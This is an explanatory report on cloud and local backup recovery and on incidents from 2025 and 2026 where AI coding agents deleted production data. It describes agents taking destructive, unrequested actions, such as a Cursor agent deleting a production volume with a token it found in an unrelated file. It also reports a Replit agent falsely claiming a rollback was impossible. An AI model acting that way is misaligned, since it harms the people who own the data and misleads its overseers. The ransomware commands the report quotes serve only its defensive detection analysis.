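A force-push always removes one means of recovery, the branch's record of its earlier states. This hardly matters when someone has rebased their own branch. On a shared branch, it is mostly a nuisance if a colleague still has the commits and somebody notices within days. The team spends an hour or so working out what happened, then merges the missing commits back.

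A force-push is "recovery-destroying" when the dropped commits are the last accessible copy, or soon will be. That can happen if the author's clone is gone, if someone prunes the server, or if nobody notices before routine cleanup. HYCU, which sells backups and so has an interest in the problem, has catalogued more than 30 ways to lose or damage repository data, and describes five as specific to agents. *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that these include a cleanup agent deleting branches that looked stale and a migration agent rewriting a dozen repositories at once. HYCU's Amarnath Rampratap points out that such jobs run at night with nobody watching. His concern about timing is sound, since a two-week grace period helps only if someone looks within two weeks.

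Smith also reports that a correct force-push and a catastrophic one are identical at the API level. That is true of the command, but the host can compare the old and new commits to find which ones the push would drop and whose names are on them. For example, a push that replaces five of Maya's commits with five rebased versions by Maya looks quite different from one that drops two of hers and adds one by an agent. The host can't determine whether Maya agreed to the push or still has a copy of the dropped commits.

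The label also fits when the remote is the backup. Git lets users define a group of remotes and push to all of them with one command. The manual's example group contains "origin", "gitlab" and "backup", and a force-push to that group overwrites the branch on all three.

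## What remains after a backup, snapshot or trash folder is deleted?

A copy often remains for a while, because many cloud services keep deleted data for days or weeks. Whether a service does this depends on the settings, the region and sometimes the version of the command-line program, and the delete command usually shows none of these. One more command can also end the grace period early.

### Trash folders and cloud drives

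File managers, such as Finder on a Mac or File Explorer on Windows, normally move a deleted file to the trash, but an agent's command-line deletes skip the trash. This matters less in a folder synced to a cloud drive. If an agent deletes a file there with `rm`, a standard delete command, the sync program usually moves the online copy to the cloud drive's own trash, and the user can restore it from the website.

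A file in the trash still takes up disk space. If an agent tries to free space by moving 40 GB of old videos to the trash, it has freed nothing yet, so it has a reason to empty the trash next. Emptying the trash permanently deletes the videos and anything else the user had put there.

Deleted local snapshots don't go to a trash folder. Once an agent deletes a Time Machine snapshot or a shadow copy (the Windows equivalent), the user needs a copy from somewhere else.

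Cloud drives also limit how many old versions of a file they keep. Google Drive, for example, may remove an old version of an uploaded file after 30 days or once 100 newer versions exist, unless the user has marked it to keep. An agent that saves a new version of a PDF every minute would reach the 100-version limit in under two hours without deleting anything.

### Object storage

Companies often keep files in object storage, such as the widely used S3 from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. S3 stores files in containers called buckets. Unless the owner turns on versioning for a bucket, S3 doesn't keep old versions of the files in it, and deleting a file is permanent.

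When versioning is on, a delete request without a version ID leaves all existing versions of the file in place, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. S3 adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the file's newest version, so anyone who requests the file gets a "not found" error. A delete request that includes a version's ID permanently removes that version.

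To bring the file back, the owner removes the marker. The instructions from AWS for doing this use the same command as a permanent deletion:

`aws s3api delete-object --bucket reports --key sales.csv --version-id ID`

This command restores the file if the ID belongs to the marker, but destroys a stored version if the ID belongs to that version. The only way to tell which it will do is to look up the ID.

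Emptying a versioned bucket deletes every version of every file, according to an answer on re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer forum. AWS's sample Python function for permanently deleting one file can also delete others, because it selects versions by prefix, which matches every file whose name starts with the given text. An agent that copied it to delete `report` would also delete all versions of `report-2025`.

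S3 can also delete files on a schedule. A rule that expires current versions just adds delete markers, while a rule that expires noncurrent versions removes them permanently. AWS charges its normal rates for every stored version, so an agent might add the second kind of rule to cut costs. If that rule keeps noncurrent versions for one day, a file that somebody deletes by mistake on Friday will probably be gone by Monday, even though the delete itself only added a marker.

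Google Cloud Storage has a soft delete feature that keeps deleted and overwritten files recoverable for a set period. According to Google Cloud, the feature is on by default for new buckets, with a period of seven days that owners can extend to 90. Nobody can purge a soft-deleted file early, and turning the feature off doesn't shorten the period for files already deleted.

Deleting the whole project (the unit that holds a customer's buckets, databases and other resources) prevents owners from using soft delete to restore anything inside. Google recommends placing a lien on important projects, which blocks their deletion, or keeping copies in a different project.

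### Disk volumes and snapshots

AWS calls its virtual disks volumes and stores their snapshots separately, so deleting a volume leaves its snapshots intact. Its Recycle Bin can hold a deleted snapshot for 1 to 365 days and a deleted volume for 1 to 7 days, according to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*. AWS announced support for volumes in November 2025 in *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*. A recovered volume includes everything up to the moment of deletion, including changes made since the last snapshot.

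The AWS Recycle Bin keeps a deleted snapshot only if it matches a retention rule that the customer has created. *Considerations for Recycle Bin* warns that any other deleted snapshot is permanently lost. Some rules match by tag, a label that users attach to a resource. If the only rule covers snapshots tagged "keep", and an agent removes that tag from an old snapshot while tidying up, the snapshot cannot be recovered once the agent deletes it.

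Once a snapshot is in the AWS Recycle Bin, nobody can delete it manually. Deleting the retention rule doesn't remove it either, according to AWS's *Delete a Recycle Bin retention rule to stop it from retaining resources*. But if an agent deletes the rule before the snapshot, and no other rule applies, the snapshot is lost immediately.

By default, users don't have permission to work with snapshots in the Recycle Bin, according to AWS's *Recover deleted snapshots from the Recycle Bin*. A developer whose agent deleted a snapshot may therefore need an administrator's help to restore it before the retention period ends.

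Companies may also notice a deletion too late. AWS sends its "deleteVolume" event when a volume is permanently removed from the bin, not when it enters. A company that relied on this event to catch mistakes would get the alert only after it could no longer restore the volume from the bin.

### Managed databases

A managed database is one that a cloud provider runs for the customer, usually with automated backups. On AWS's service, RDS, these backups allow point-in-time recovery, which restores the database to a chosen moment. Owners can also take snapshots manually.

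By default, deleting an RDS database also permanently deletes its automated backups, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Manual snapshots survive. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, the user can also retain the automated backups or have RDS take a final snapshot before deletion. Retained backups eventually expire, but a final snapshot doesn't, so AWS recommends taking one even when the user retains the backups.

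The command for deleting an RDS database requires either a name for the final snapshot or the option `--skip-final-snapshot`. RDS can't take a final snapshot of a database in a failed state, so an agent that gets an error while deleting one may correctly conclude that it has to skip the snapshot. It should then check whether an older snapshot exists.

AWS advises customers to contact its support team immediately after a mistaken deletion, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". AWS doesn't promise this, so an agent can't assume that support will succeed. Google's engineers recommend a similar safeguard called lazy deletion, in which the provider keeps data for up to a few weeks after the customer's application loses access to it.

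RDS customers often run read replicas, which are live copies of a database that handle some of its queries. When someone deletes the main database, RDS turns each replica in the same region into a standalone database, so the data can survive. However, replicas also copy any mistake made inside the main database.

Databases that agents create may start with weaker protection if the agents use an API or command line instead of a web console. By default, RDS keeps automated backups for one day for databases created through the API or command line and seven days for those created in the console, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*. The console also turns on deletion protection by default, so a person deleting a database there has to turn off the protection and then type "delete me".

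Google's Cloud SQL stores standard backups in the same project as the database. According to Google Cloud, they are deleted with the database unless the owner retains them or takes a final backup. Cloud SQL keeps a final backup for 30 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview*. Anyone with the right permission can delete a retained backup sooner, and that deletion is irreversible. Google also sells "enhanced" backups, stored in a separate vault. If the vault is in another project, these backups survive even if the database's project is deleted.

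On Microsoft's Azure SQL, whether a deleted server can be restored may depend on its age. Microsoft's *Restore a database from a backup in Azure SQL Database* warns that deleting a server also deletes all its databases and their point-in-time backups, and that the server can't be restored. But Microsoft now offers a preview of soft delete, which allows a deleted server to be restored for up to seven days. This is on automatically for servers more than two years old and off by default for newer ones.

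Customers have occasionally recovered a server in other ways. In a June 2025 thread on Microsoft Q&A (2025), a staff member reported restoring a customer's deleted SQL server "from the back end".

Other Azure databases have different recovery periods. In the documentation for Azure's Chinese regions, Microsoft's *Restore a deleted server in Azure Database for PostgreSQL flexible server* gives a period of five days but doesn't guarantee that the restore will work. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)* gives a default of one day, which an authorised user can end early with a purge.

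### Backup vaults

A backup vault is a store that a backup service manages separately from the systems it protects. Azure Backup's soft delete, which keeps deleted backups for 14 days, is among the stronger protections. Owners can extend that period to 180 days. Microsoft says nobody can turn soft delete off in regions where the newest rules are fully in force for Azure Backup's main type of vault. It also says it sends an email warning on the 12th day, before permanently deleting the backup on the 15th.

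In regions where these rules are still in preview, older versions of Microsoft's API can turn soft delete off and delete backups immediately. If soft delete is already off for a vault in one of these regions, version 2.75.0 or later of Azure's command-line program still soft-deletes a backup, while earlier versions delete it immediately. The same command from an agent could therefore delete a backup permanently or leave it recoverable, depending on which version is installed on the developer's laptop.

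Azure's soft delete doesn't protect every copy. Azure keeps snapshots of virtual machines for quick restores, and users can delete these directly before the soft-delete period ends. Soft delete doesn't cover locally stored backups of Azure file shares at all.

Restoring a soft-deleted backup brings back the old data, but scheduled backups stay stopped until someone resumes them. An agent that reverses its own mistake and reports success may leave the company with no new backups.

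### Backups stored with the original

Some services delete backups along with the original. RDS does this by default with automated backups, and Cloud SQL does it with standard backups unless someone has chosen to retain them. PocketOS lost a volume's backups this way when its agent deleted the volume at the hosting company Railway.

The text of a deletion command doesn't show what will remain afterward. "Delete volume" leaves the snapshots intact on AWS but removed the backups at Railway. To predict the result, a person or program has to find out where the backups are and which settings apply.

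Automation tools can make the setting even easier to miss. Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a configuration file. By default, it deletes an RDS database's automated backups along with the database, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. The default applies when the file leaves the setting out, so someone reviewing the file might not see it. GitLab's engineers wanted to change the setting for one of their hosted products so that they could still restore a database if Terraform deleted it inadvertently.

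### Losing recovery without a delete command

Switching off future backups usually leaves the existing ones alone. RDS is an exception. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, setting a database's retention period to zero disables automated backups and deletes all those that already exist:

`aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier mydb --backup-retention-period 0 --apply-immediately`

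The word "delete" doesn't appear in this command. An agent could also have a legitimate reason to run it, since AWS says an owner might want to disable backups while loading large amounts of data. Changing the retention period back to seven days doesn't recover the old backups, so the owner can restore the database only to points after backups resumed.

If someone shortens the retention period in an Azure Backup policy, the backups that would have expired go into soft delete instead, and lengthening the period again restores them. This doesn't apply to log backups of SQL Server and SAP HANA databases.

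Suspending versioning on an S3 bucket leaves earlier versions in place, but S3 gives any file uploaded during the suspension the version ID "null". If someone deletes such a file without specifying a version, S3 permanently replaces its content with a delete marker, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*. Before the suspension, the same command would only have hidden the content, which could still be recovered.

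Companies also turn soft delete off to save money. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* includes a single command that turns it off for every bucket in a project, and a script that finds buckets where it costs more than a chosen threshold. According to Instaclustr, NetApp announced that it would disable soft delete on all Google buckets created for its Instaclustr platform, because it considered the feature unnecessary there and a source of extra costs. An agent that turned off soft delete to save money would be following an ordinary practice, but doing so would be a serious mistake on some buckets.

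Google's web console ranks buckets by how much soft-deleted data they hold, so that owners can turn soft delete off where it costs most. A bucket that has just had a large accidental deletion would rank near the top. Turning soft delete off wouldn't affect the files already deleted, but any files deleted by mistake afterwards would be permanently lost.

When a backup job stops, the existing copies may keep expiring on schedule, so with a seven-day retention period, the last one could disappear a week later. Cloud SQL partly guards against this by trying to keep at least one recent daily backup of every active database, which the owner can request through customer support. On AWS, deleting a continuous backup, which records changes as they happen, also stops future continuous backups, according to an older version of the *delete-recovery-point* documentation.

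Deleting an encryption key can make backups useless even if they are stored in a separate vault. If a customer encrypts a Cloud SQL database with their own key, Google's enhanced backups use that key, not the vault's. An agent that destroys the key while cleaning up an old database leaves the backup in place but unreadable. Providers usually delay destroying keys for this reason. AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, during which an administrator can cancel the deletion.

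### The second call

On many of these systems, an ordinary delete is recoverable, and a different action makes the loss permanent.

| System | What an ordinary delete leaves | Who can restore it | What can make the loss permanent sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash on a personal computer | The file | The user | Emptying the trash |
| Local disk snapshot | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing more is needed |
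| S3 with versioning | All earlier versions | Anyone allowed to remove the delete marker | Deleting versions by ID, emptying the bucket or adding an expiry rule |
| Google Cloud Storage | The file, for 7 days by default | Users with permission to restore | Turning off soft delete beforehand, or deleting the project |
| AWS disk snapshot | The snapshot, for 1 to 365 days, if a rule matches | Users with permission for the Recycle Bin | Removing the rule or its matching tag beforehand |
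| Amazon RDS database | Manual snapshots, plus automated backups if retained | Database administrators; perhaps AWS Support for six days | Deleting the snapshots or retained backups |
| Cloud SQL, standard backups | Final or retained backups, if the owner chose them | Database administrators | Deleting those backups or the project |
| Azure SQL server | The server, for up to 7 days, if soft delete is on | Users with the SQL Server contributor role | Setting the period to zero and deleting the server |
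| Azure Backup | The backup, for at least 14 days if soft delete is on | Backup administrators | Using an older API version in some regions |

The most dangerous call is often the second deletion, such as emptying the trash or deleting a file's old versions. But on systems that don't allow an early purge, including Google Cloud Storage and AWS's Recycle Bin, the dangerous call comes first, because the protection has to be removed before the deletion. A scheme that rates "delete snapshot" as high risk but treats "delete retention rule" as a routine settings change would underrate that call. Some services also offer locks that prevent anyone from removing the protection early.

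Agents may go on to the second call simply because the first one often doesn't achieve their goal. Google Cloud Storage still charges for soft-deleted files, and S3 still charges for old versions. Deleted volumes in AWS's Recycle Bin still count towards the customer's quota, so an agent that deletes a volume to make room for a new one may still be unable to create the new one. Azure Backup avoids part of this problem by not charging for the default 14-day retention period.

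To permanently delete an Azure SQL server that is already in soft delete, a user must restore it, set its soft-delete period to zero and delete it again. If an approval system checked each step separately, the second delete would look much like the first, which was recoverable.

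## What happened when AI agents deleted data together with its backups?

In the best-documented cases, an agent deleted a disk volume or a database, which also deleted the backups because the system stored them with the data or deleted both by default. None of these agents appears to have deleted a backup to prevent recovery. In two cases, the owner thought recent data was gone until the hosting company found a copy that the owner couldn't see.

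### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, published a long account the next day.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the service that is meant to be separate from production, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

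Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production data on the volume and the volume's backups. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it after the fact. The agent also quoted one of its rules, which prohibited destructive Git commands, such as a force-push or hard reset, unless the user asked for them. The rule's literal wording doesn't cover deleting a cloud volume, which is usually much harder to undo than a force-push.

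Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from Crane's customers, rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

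On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, describes the customer as back up "with all their data".

### Where the PocketOS reports differ

Crane's post settles the date, since he calls 23 April "the day before our incident". AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April.

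Secondhand reports are less clear about how long the outage lasted and how much data was lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. That is roughly how long Crane had waited for an answer when he published his post, and by then his customers were already working again, with three months of data missing. The data apparently stayed missing until Monday, but if Railway's account is right, none of it was permanently lost.

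Crane and Railway also describe the backups differently. Crane writes that the call deleted them. Abdelwahab writes that the call triggered a cascading delete (one that also removes linked items), which made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. He says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but he doesn't specify which copy Railway used for PocketOS. Railway was able to restore the recent data, which Crane couldn't do himself.

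The two sides also disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this token had far more access than its job required. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But Crane used the token to manage domains, so it may have needed access to production anyway. He wanted tokens limited to certain operations, so that one made for managing domains couldn't delete a volume.

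### What Railway changed, and what it told other customers

Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the API deleted it immediately. Railway then gave the API the same 48-hour soft delete and began delaying backup deletion too. It also promised to review how users create tokens. A reply to sungkhum's question on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed the 48-hour grace period.

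A 48-hour recovery window would have been long enough for Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes. But a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would have been unrecoverable by Sunday afternoon, so noticing on Monday would have been too late.

In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer asks for any surviving copy of a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. But Abdelwahab's description of the disaster backups implies that Railway had a copy of this customer's data too. The employee may not have known about the copy, or it may not have been usable.

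Railway's safeguards also depend on how the data was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a running database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply calls these "two very different scenarios" because deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure, and Railway keeps a snapshot so that it can reverse the deletion.

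Deleting the tables inside the database would probably have harmed PocketOS less than deleting the volume did. The volume's backups would have survived, and Crane could have restored one himself without waiting for Railway.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Claude Code deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses on 26 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its owner, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), blames himself for relying too much on the agent.

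Grigorev notes in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, the tool involved. He was moving another project's website to AWS and added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and Grigorev's was still on his old computer. The deletion followed in five steps:

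1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the infrastructure as nonexistent and started creating a second set of resources. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool.
3. During the cleanup, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
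5. The agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. The old state file listed the production platform, so the command destroyed that.

Grigorev saw the agent's reasoning and let it continue. The same command might have removed only the duplicates if the agent had used the newer state file. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for a person to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait for confirmation.

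The automated snapshots disappeared with the database. AWS's event log showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that AWS had received a request to delete everything, but they also found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see.

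AWS restored the snapshot about a day after the deletion, and the course platform came back online. One table held 1,943,200 rows. If AWS used the 2 a.m. snapshot, any work students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would have been missing, but Grigorev doesn't mention such a loss.

While he waited, Grigorev planned how to rebuild the current course. He would have permanently lost the older ones. He has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and he restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works.

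### Losses on people's own computers

People have had less success recovering files deleted from personal computers, where there is usually no hosting company to help. In December 2025, for example, an agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive, and the user recovered little.

Saw_Moe reported a smaller Antigravity deletion on Google's forum. The agent tried to remove one conflicting folder and instead deleted a web project's source code. It used the Windows command `rd /s /q`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation or using the Recycle Bin. The reply on the forum recommended always using Git with agents. This is good advice, but if an agent deletes the whole project folder, the Git history survives only if someone has pushed it elsewhere.

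#### Files deleted through links, September 2026

A developer named Craig reported losing both his files and their local history to Claude Code. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ["I broke something." Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files]. Craig had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project on Windows. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote one that would delete the old mirror first.

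The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files in the folders they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. Craig believes that the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script took 103 seconds, and the agent gave its warning only after the script had finished.

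Much of the mirror, which looked like a second copy of the project, apparently consisted of links to the original. Even without this accident, it couldn't have replaced the linked files if the original had failed.

The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and Craig had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the Reddit post behind the story has since been deleted.

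#### A home directory mistaken for a backup, August 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another case, in which an agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error. How much the user recovered is unclear.

A risk-tier scheme might reasonably let an agent delete a temporary backup it has just made, since this is normally harmless. Allowing this is safe only if something checks that the path leads to the temporary copy.

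#### The Mythic Society, July 2026

The Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, lost about 15% of its archive on 19 July 2026, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*. Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, was clearing a web application's cache in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Its command was meant to insert each cache folder's name into a delete instruction, but incorrect quotation marks left the name blank. The instruction became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything in the file system.

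WSL2 makes the computer's Windows drives available as folders inside Linux, so the deletion spread to them. It ran for about four minutes, until the project's director shut WSL2 down by hand. Recovery programs could still list the names of deleted files, but the contents had been replaced by zeros. The organisation lost the only photographs of some heritage sites and later spent about $18,000 on new storage and offsite tapes.

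The CyberSec Guru suggests that the delete command gained administrator rights as it ran, which `rm` cannot do. The account of the failed recovery is more plausible. When someone deletes a file from a solid-state drive, the operating system can send the drive a command, called TRIM, that marks the file's space as free. The drive may then erase that space within minutes, which defeats most recovery software.

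Docker, which sells tools for isolating programs, describes the same problem on a Mac. Claude Code deleted a user's home directory, including family photos and years of project files. TRIM had cleared the space by the time anyone tried to recover the files, and the user got nothing back.

### First reports that were wrong

Some first reports are wrong about the backup or the agent. In July 2025, the Replit agent falsely told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding a database that he could have restored.

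The loss of a Swedish television season in October 2026 probably didn't involve an AI agent, although the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that it did. According to Aftonbladet, a production company had given an agent access to its server, and the agent deleted the fully edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats Aftonbladet's report that nobody could restore the project and that hundreds of days of work were lost.

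*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, and TV4 postponed the premiere from November to 2027. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports the same explanation. TV4's finding is the best evidence available, but it isn't independent, because TV4 was investigating a failure in one of its own productions.

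Users can also blame the wrong program. One developer reported that Claude Code kept resetting a project and destroying uncommitted work, but later traced the resets to a tool they had built and left running in the background.

### Which copies were lost, and who recovered them

| Case | Copies lost | How the agent destroyed them | What came back | Who recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database | It deleted the database; the means of rolling back survived | The database | The user, through a rollback |
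| Antigravity, December 2025 | The files on a whole drive | It deleted the originals and skipped the Recycle Bin | Little | The user, with limited success |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The live database and its automated snapshots | The snapshots went with the original | The database | AWS, in about a day |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live volume and its backups, as far as the owner could see | The backups went with the original | All data, according to Railway | Railway, in about three days |
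| Mythic Society, July 2026 | About 15% of an archive, including some only copies | It deleted the originals by accident | None of that 15% | Nobody |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | A home directory | It meant to delete a temporary backup | Unclear | Unclear |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | A mirror, live files and local Git history | It targeted the mirror and hit the rest by accident | No reported recovery | Nobody, as far as reports show |
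| Swedish television season, October 2026 | The finished edit; the backup had failed | TV4 found that no AI was involved | The raw footage survived | Editors had to recut the season |

### What such cases can show

In both the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the software carried out the requests it received. The cases show that some losses are possible with ordinary tools and settings. An agent with a valid token can delete a database and its backups in one call, and a cleanup command can destroy the wrong system while a careful engineer watches.

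These reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many times agents deleted things safely over the same period. A founder who has lost three months of bookings also has more reason to write about it than someone who simply restores last night's backup. In July 2026, users also reported that agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases. Even a confirmed deletion reveals little about whether the data could be recovered unless someone also establishes which other copies existed.

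Most accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his criticism of Cursor and Railway. Railway promotes its own products for agents in its response, and Docker sells a form of protection against the accidents it describes. The main facts of the PocketOS case are still well supported, because Crane and Railway agree on the command, the misplaced token and the immediate deletion. Grigorev's account is also fairly credible, because it is detailed and he puts most of the blame on himself.

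An account published soon after a deletion can also make a recoverable loss look permanent. Crane published his post while three months of data still seemed to be gone, and Railway recovered it two days later.

All three hosted databases in the table were recovered, while most losses on people's own computers were permanent. A plausible reason is that hosting companies often keep extra copies, and a personal solid-state drive may erase deleted files quickly. But the pattern may not hold, because the cases are few and selectively reported. Railway told the customer in *Postgress volume lost* that another hosted database was gone.

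The argument for a high risk tier is most distinctive when an agent deletes only a backup and leaves the data intact, but no case in the table shows this. The cases therefore can't confirm that such deletions are especially dangerous. They also don't show that such deletions are rare, because one may be discovered only months after the agent's session ends and may then look like an ordinary backup failure.

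Hidden copies also make it harder to classify a deletion as irreversible. A scheme that rated the PocketOS deletion as recoverable because the provider might have a copy would rely on something neither Crane nor his agent could check beforehand.

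## How does software recognise a command that destroys recovery?

Software can recognise some recovery-destroying commands from their text alone, because certain programs exist mainly to manage backups and snapshots. Ordinary commands are harder to judge. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the last backup, so the software has to check which other copies exist.

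### Rules written to catch ransomware

Security teams were writing rules for these commands years before people gave AI agents access to a command line. MITRE added "Inhibit System Recovery" (T1490) to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack techniques, in April 2019. The entry now lists dozens of malicious programs and hacking groups, many of which used tools that come with Windows. `vssadmin`, `wmic` and `diskshadow` can delete shadow copies, which are Windows' disk snapshots. `wbadmin` can delete the backup catalogue, which records what the backups cover and where they are, and `bcdedit` can turn off automatic repair.

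A typical command from the entry deletes every shadow copy without asking for confirmation:

`vssadmin.exe delete shadows /all /quiet`

Published rules recognise this command in different ways. MITRE's *Detecting Shadow Copy Deletion or Resize* (2021) searches the command line of each newly started program for "vssadmin", "delete" and "shadows", in that order. *Volume Shadow Copy Deleted or Resized via VssAdmin*, a rule from Elastic, which sells security software, first checks that the program is `vssadmin`. It then searches the arguments, the words after the program's name, for "delete" or "resize" and for a word that starts with "shadows".

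If an administrator searches notes for the phrase "vssadmin delete shadows", MITRE's rule would raise an alert, because the search program's command line contains all three words. Elastic's rule would not, because the program that started was a search tool.

Both rules also cover resizing the storage space for shadow copies. The Ryuk ransomware used a resize to force Windows to delete copies.

These rules can treat a command as suspicious by itself because few people ever have a reason to run it. Elastic's *Backup Deletion with Wbadmin* notes that administrators sometimes delete a corrupted catalogue, but that "overall the activity is unlikely to be legitimate". A false alarm also does little harm, since it takes some of an analyst's time but doesn't stop anyone's work. How seriously to take a match is a separate decision, and Elastic gives this rule a risk score of only 21, compared with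 73 for its shadow-copy rule.

According to Elastic's guidance, backup retention, storage maintenance and lab resets can all involve deleting one of a system's shadow copies or resizing the storage reserved for them. Analysts should therefore check whether the command deletes every shadow copy or only one, which program launched it, and whether other recovery tampering or encryption followed. Rulehound's *Shadow Copies Deletion Using Operating Systems Utilities* (2019), a summary of a rule in the shared Sigma format, also warns that ordinary administration can cause false positives.

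Some detection methods use system logs or sequences of actions instead of relying on the text of one command. MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection for T1490* (2025) also uses the log where Windows Backup records that a catalogue has been deleted. For cloud accounts, MITRE recommends watching for calls that disable snapshot schedules, backup policies or versioning, followed by the deletion of a snapshot or volume. That would catch an agent that deletes a retention rule and then the snapshot the rule protected.

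Two assumptions behind these rules are weaker for agents. An agent may delete snapshots simply to free disk space, and it normally runs under its user's own account, so the account name reveals little. Elastic's catalogue rule searches recent logs every five minutes, which is soon enough to start an investigation but too late to save the catalogue. The software around an agent, however, can check a command before running it.

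### Deleting a folder called "old"

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to free up space on a server. The folder `/srv/shop/old` holds three backups of the shop's database, and there are no others. The agent proposes this command, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking:

`rm -rf old`

#### Lists of text patterns

The simplest check compares the command with a list of dangerous patterns. *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a blog post from July 2026, describes such a list in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex blocks forced deletions of directories such as the root of the disk or the user's home directory. After users reported that agents running GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, OpenAI extended the list to cover more ways of writing the same deletion.

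A list like this is fast, and anyone can read it to see what it blocks. But a pattern for the root or home directory doesn't match `rm -rf old`. A pattern for every `rm -rf` would match it, but would also stop `rm -rf build`, which usually removes files that a program can recreate. Searching for the word "backup" wouldn't help either, because `rm -rf old` doesn't contain it.

#### Parsing the command

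A parser splits a command into the program, its options and its target. It can also separate several commands written on one line. OpenAI gives the example of `git add . && rm -rf /`, which starts with a harmless command and ends with one that deletes the whole disk. Codex splits the line, applies its rules to each part and uses the strictest result.

Codex splits a line this way only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. It doesn't split lines that contain variables or wildcards, because the shell (the program that runs the commands) replaces those with actual names later. In the Mythic Society's case, the text contained a placeholder for a name, and the name came out blank when the shell filled it in.

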